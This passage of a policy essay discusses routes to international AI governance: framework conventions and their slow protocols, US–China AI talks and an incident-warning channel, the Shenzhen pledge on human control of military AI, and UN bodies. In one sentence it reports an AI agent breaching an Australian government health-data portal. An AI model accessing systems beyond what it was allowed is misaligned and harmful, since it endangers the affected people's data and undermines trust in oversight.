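Governments could make the founding treaty easier to sign by writing it as a framework convention, which sets an objective, some principles and a regular meeting of its members. The members then negotiate the hardest parts, their specific duties, in separate agreements called protocols. A state can join the framework and decline a protocol it dislikes.

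Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose such a treaty for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They name three challenges that may need international cooperation: sharing the benefits of advanced AI, managing risks such as weapons and loss of control, and making legitimate decisions about what AI should mean for humanity's future. The last is close to what Faggella calls steering, and few other proposals for AI treaties include it.

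This structure would suit the body Faggella proposes. The framework could set up a forum for discussing long-term goals, and separate protocols could cover AI monitoring and heritable gene editing, so that work on one would not have to wait for the other.

The main drawback is delay. Three earlier framework conventions took very different amounts of time to produce binding rules.

| Subject | Framework adopted | First protocol adopted | Protocol took effect | Total |
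|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 4 years |
| Climate change | 1992 | 1997 | 2005 | 13 years |
| Tobacco | 2003 | 2012 | 2018 | 15 years |

If governments adopted a framework for AI in 2027 and moved at these speeds, its first protocol would take effect in 2031, 2040 or 2042. Even 2031 may be too late for a rule on superintelligence. The ozone negotiators also had unusual help, because scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months after governments adopted the framework, and the protocol covered a short list of chemicals. The United States never ratified the first climate protocol or the tobacco convention.

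Another danger is that governments take credit for signing the framework but never agree on a protocol. To avoid this, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) suggests a hybrid treaty with a wide scope that also includes specific duties from the start where states already agree. Reporting serious AI incidents would be a natural candidate, since the United States and China have accepted the idea in principle.

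A binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began work on it in 2022 and negotiated for about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed in 2024, but China took no part in the negotiations. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful AI can become. It also leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt work on national security, which is where a secret superintelligence project would most likely be.

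### A bargain between the United States and China

The two leading states could begin with an agreement between themselves. They would need to agree on fewer points than a conference of 193 governments, and together they have most of the projects that a transparency committee would want to inspect.

This approach has precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed within two months to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 1967, they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country has since joined. But China and France did not join until 1992, and many countries without nuclear weapons still resent that the treaty let five states keep theirs.

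The record so far is more modest. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the United States and China agreed to hold formal talks on AI, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026) reported. They held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

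The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks are about superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to "AI".

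For the incident channel to work, each government first has to learn about incidents in its own country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He also expects the channel to need technical staff. The channel might be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country, or if an accidental cyberattack shut down a hospital.

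Third countries would have reason to want these warnings. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data, yet a channel between Washington and Beijing excludes Australia. The United States might share a warning with an ally, but most countries would depend on the goodwill of one side or the other.

In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could be an early step towards a shared measure of dangerous capability, which any limit would need. On 17 November, with the next round of talks still to come, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel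 or what would follow an alert. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the round took place.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to launch any major military operation without a human taking part, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

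This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is weaker. In 2024, an official Chinese summary echoed the American account, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. After Shenzhen, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

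The wording could also cover both a commander who approves each strike and one who approves a whole campaign once and lets AI choose thousands of targets, since both involve a human. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. This would be hard to do, because an outsider who watched a drone strike could not tell whether a person had approved it.

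### Neither government wants a slowdown

None of these agreements limits how powerful AI may become. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Beijing seems unlikely to propose a slowdown, since China's foreign ministry has accused American companies of fearmongering. But Trump is the main source for the claim that China has rejected one.

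Trump sounded more flexible after Shenzhen. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", which is how a leader would describe a prisoner's dilemma. A bargain to limit AI is more likely if both presidents come to believe that the winner might lose control of the AI.

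Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The talks can still help officials on both sides understand the risks, and the working relationships would be useful if an accident changed their leaders' minds.

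The Trump administration has meanwhile relied on companies to regulate themselves. In late September, Trump and AI companies signed an agreement that he called morally binding. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), in the Czech newspaper iDNES.cz, the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. These auditors could supply some of the reports that the incident channel needs. But a company that breaks a moral commitment faces no legal penalty, and a rival government has little reason to trust auditors whom the company pays.

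Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. The AI talks began inside the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily stop them. A separate office for AI incidents, with its own staff, would be harder to use as a bargaining chip.

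A private bargain can also offend the countries whose help it needs. In December 1945, the American secretary of state angered Britain and France by negotiating directly with Moscow over atomic energy. Tracking AI chips would require cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If Washington and Beijing settled the rules between themselves and then asked these countries to enforce them, some would reasonably demand a say.

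### Growth from existing institutions

The UN has already created two bodies for AI. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, for civilian uses only.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI and publishes a report every year. It may inform policy but not prescribe it. The UN General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against them and said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

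The panel published its first report in July 2026, when governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next dialogue will be in New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue resemble the UN's arrangements for climate change, in which scientists assess the evidence and governments decide what to do. But the dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and the panel has no right to enter a company or see an unreleased model.

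NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed that the dialogue produce six results over several years, including a common framework for evaluating frontier AI and a paper on how to make the many existing institutions work together. An evaluation framework would be especially useful to a transparency committee, since countries could develop and test it before they agreed on any limit.

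Smaller groups have moved faster. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

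The Bridgetown summit in Barbados called for a global framework on AI risks within a year. UN secretary-general António Guterres made the same demand on 23 November and also called for independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The ozone negotiators needed two years to get from a framework to a protocol. Governments could probably write a declaration within a year, but a binding agreement with inspectors would be very hard to reach in that time.

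### A network instead of a single body

Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who has advised the Chinese government on AI, doubts that a single organisation could govern AI. He favours an adaptive network of institutions with overlapping responsibilities. AI changes too quickly for one set of fixed rules, and it affects areas as different as medicine, trade and war, in which existing institutions have some expertise. Institutions in a network can also try different rules and copy the ones that work.

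His argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. A health agency is better placed than a new AI bureaucracy to judge a medical chatbot. A network can also keep working when one member blocks a decision, which matters when the United States is leaving UN agencies and China is unlikely to join a body that Americans control.

The argument is weaker for superintelligence. If five institutions each monitor part of the problem, a company can choose the most lenient one, or each institution can assume that another is checking. Somebody also has to decide when a training run must stop. Several organisations in a network could test models to inform that decision, but it must be clear who makes it.

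A network can also perform only the tasks that at least one of its members has. The table compares the functions of Faggella's proposed body with what existed in early December 2026.

| Function | AI | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Setting long-term goals | No institution | No institution |
| Scientific assessment | UN scientific panel | No permanent panel for the whole field |
| Discussion among all states | Global Dialogue | UNESCO for neurotechnology; WHO for gene editing |
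| Directing research | National funders and companies | National funders and companies |
| Binding international rules | Council of Europe convention, with exemptions for defence and security | Oviedo Convention, for about 30 European states |
| Monitoring development | No international inspectors | WHO register of gene-editing trials, which relies on researchers to report |
| Warning of incidents | US–China channel; Paris Call | No shared system beyond the WHO's proposals for gene editing |
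| Penalties | National law; export controls | National law; bans in sport |

Discussion and scientific advice are the easiest functions to build on. There is little monitoring of either technology, but governments could extend what they have. For example, the US–China channel could lead to exchanges of inspectors.

Nobody has the job of setting long-term goals. In the Declaration on Future Generations, adopted at the UN in 2024, governments promised to consider the interests of people not yet born. The declaration does not address whether those people should share the world with superintelligent machines, or whether some of them should have enhanced minds. The Global Dialogue covers AI and UNESCO's recommendation covers neurotechnology, so neither is a natural place to compare a future shaped by AI with one shaped by neurotechnology.

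This gap might be easy to fill, because describing possible futures requires no inspectors and binds nobody. Governments could ask the scientific panel, joined by enhancement specialists for this task, to describe a few scenarios, and could then discuss them in New York in 2027. The American vote against the panel is a serious obstacle, but even if the United States took no part, its officials could learn from the scenarios which futures other countries feared most.
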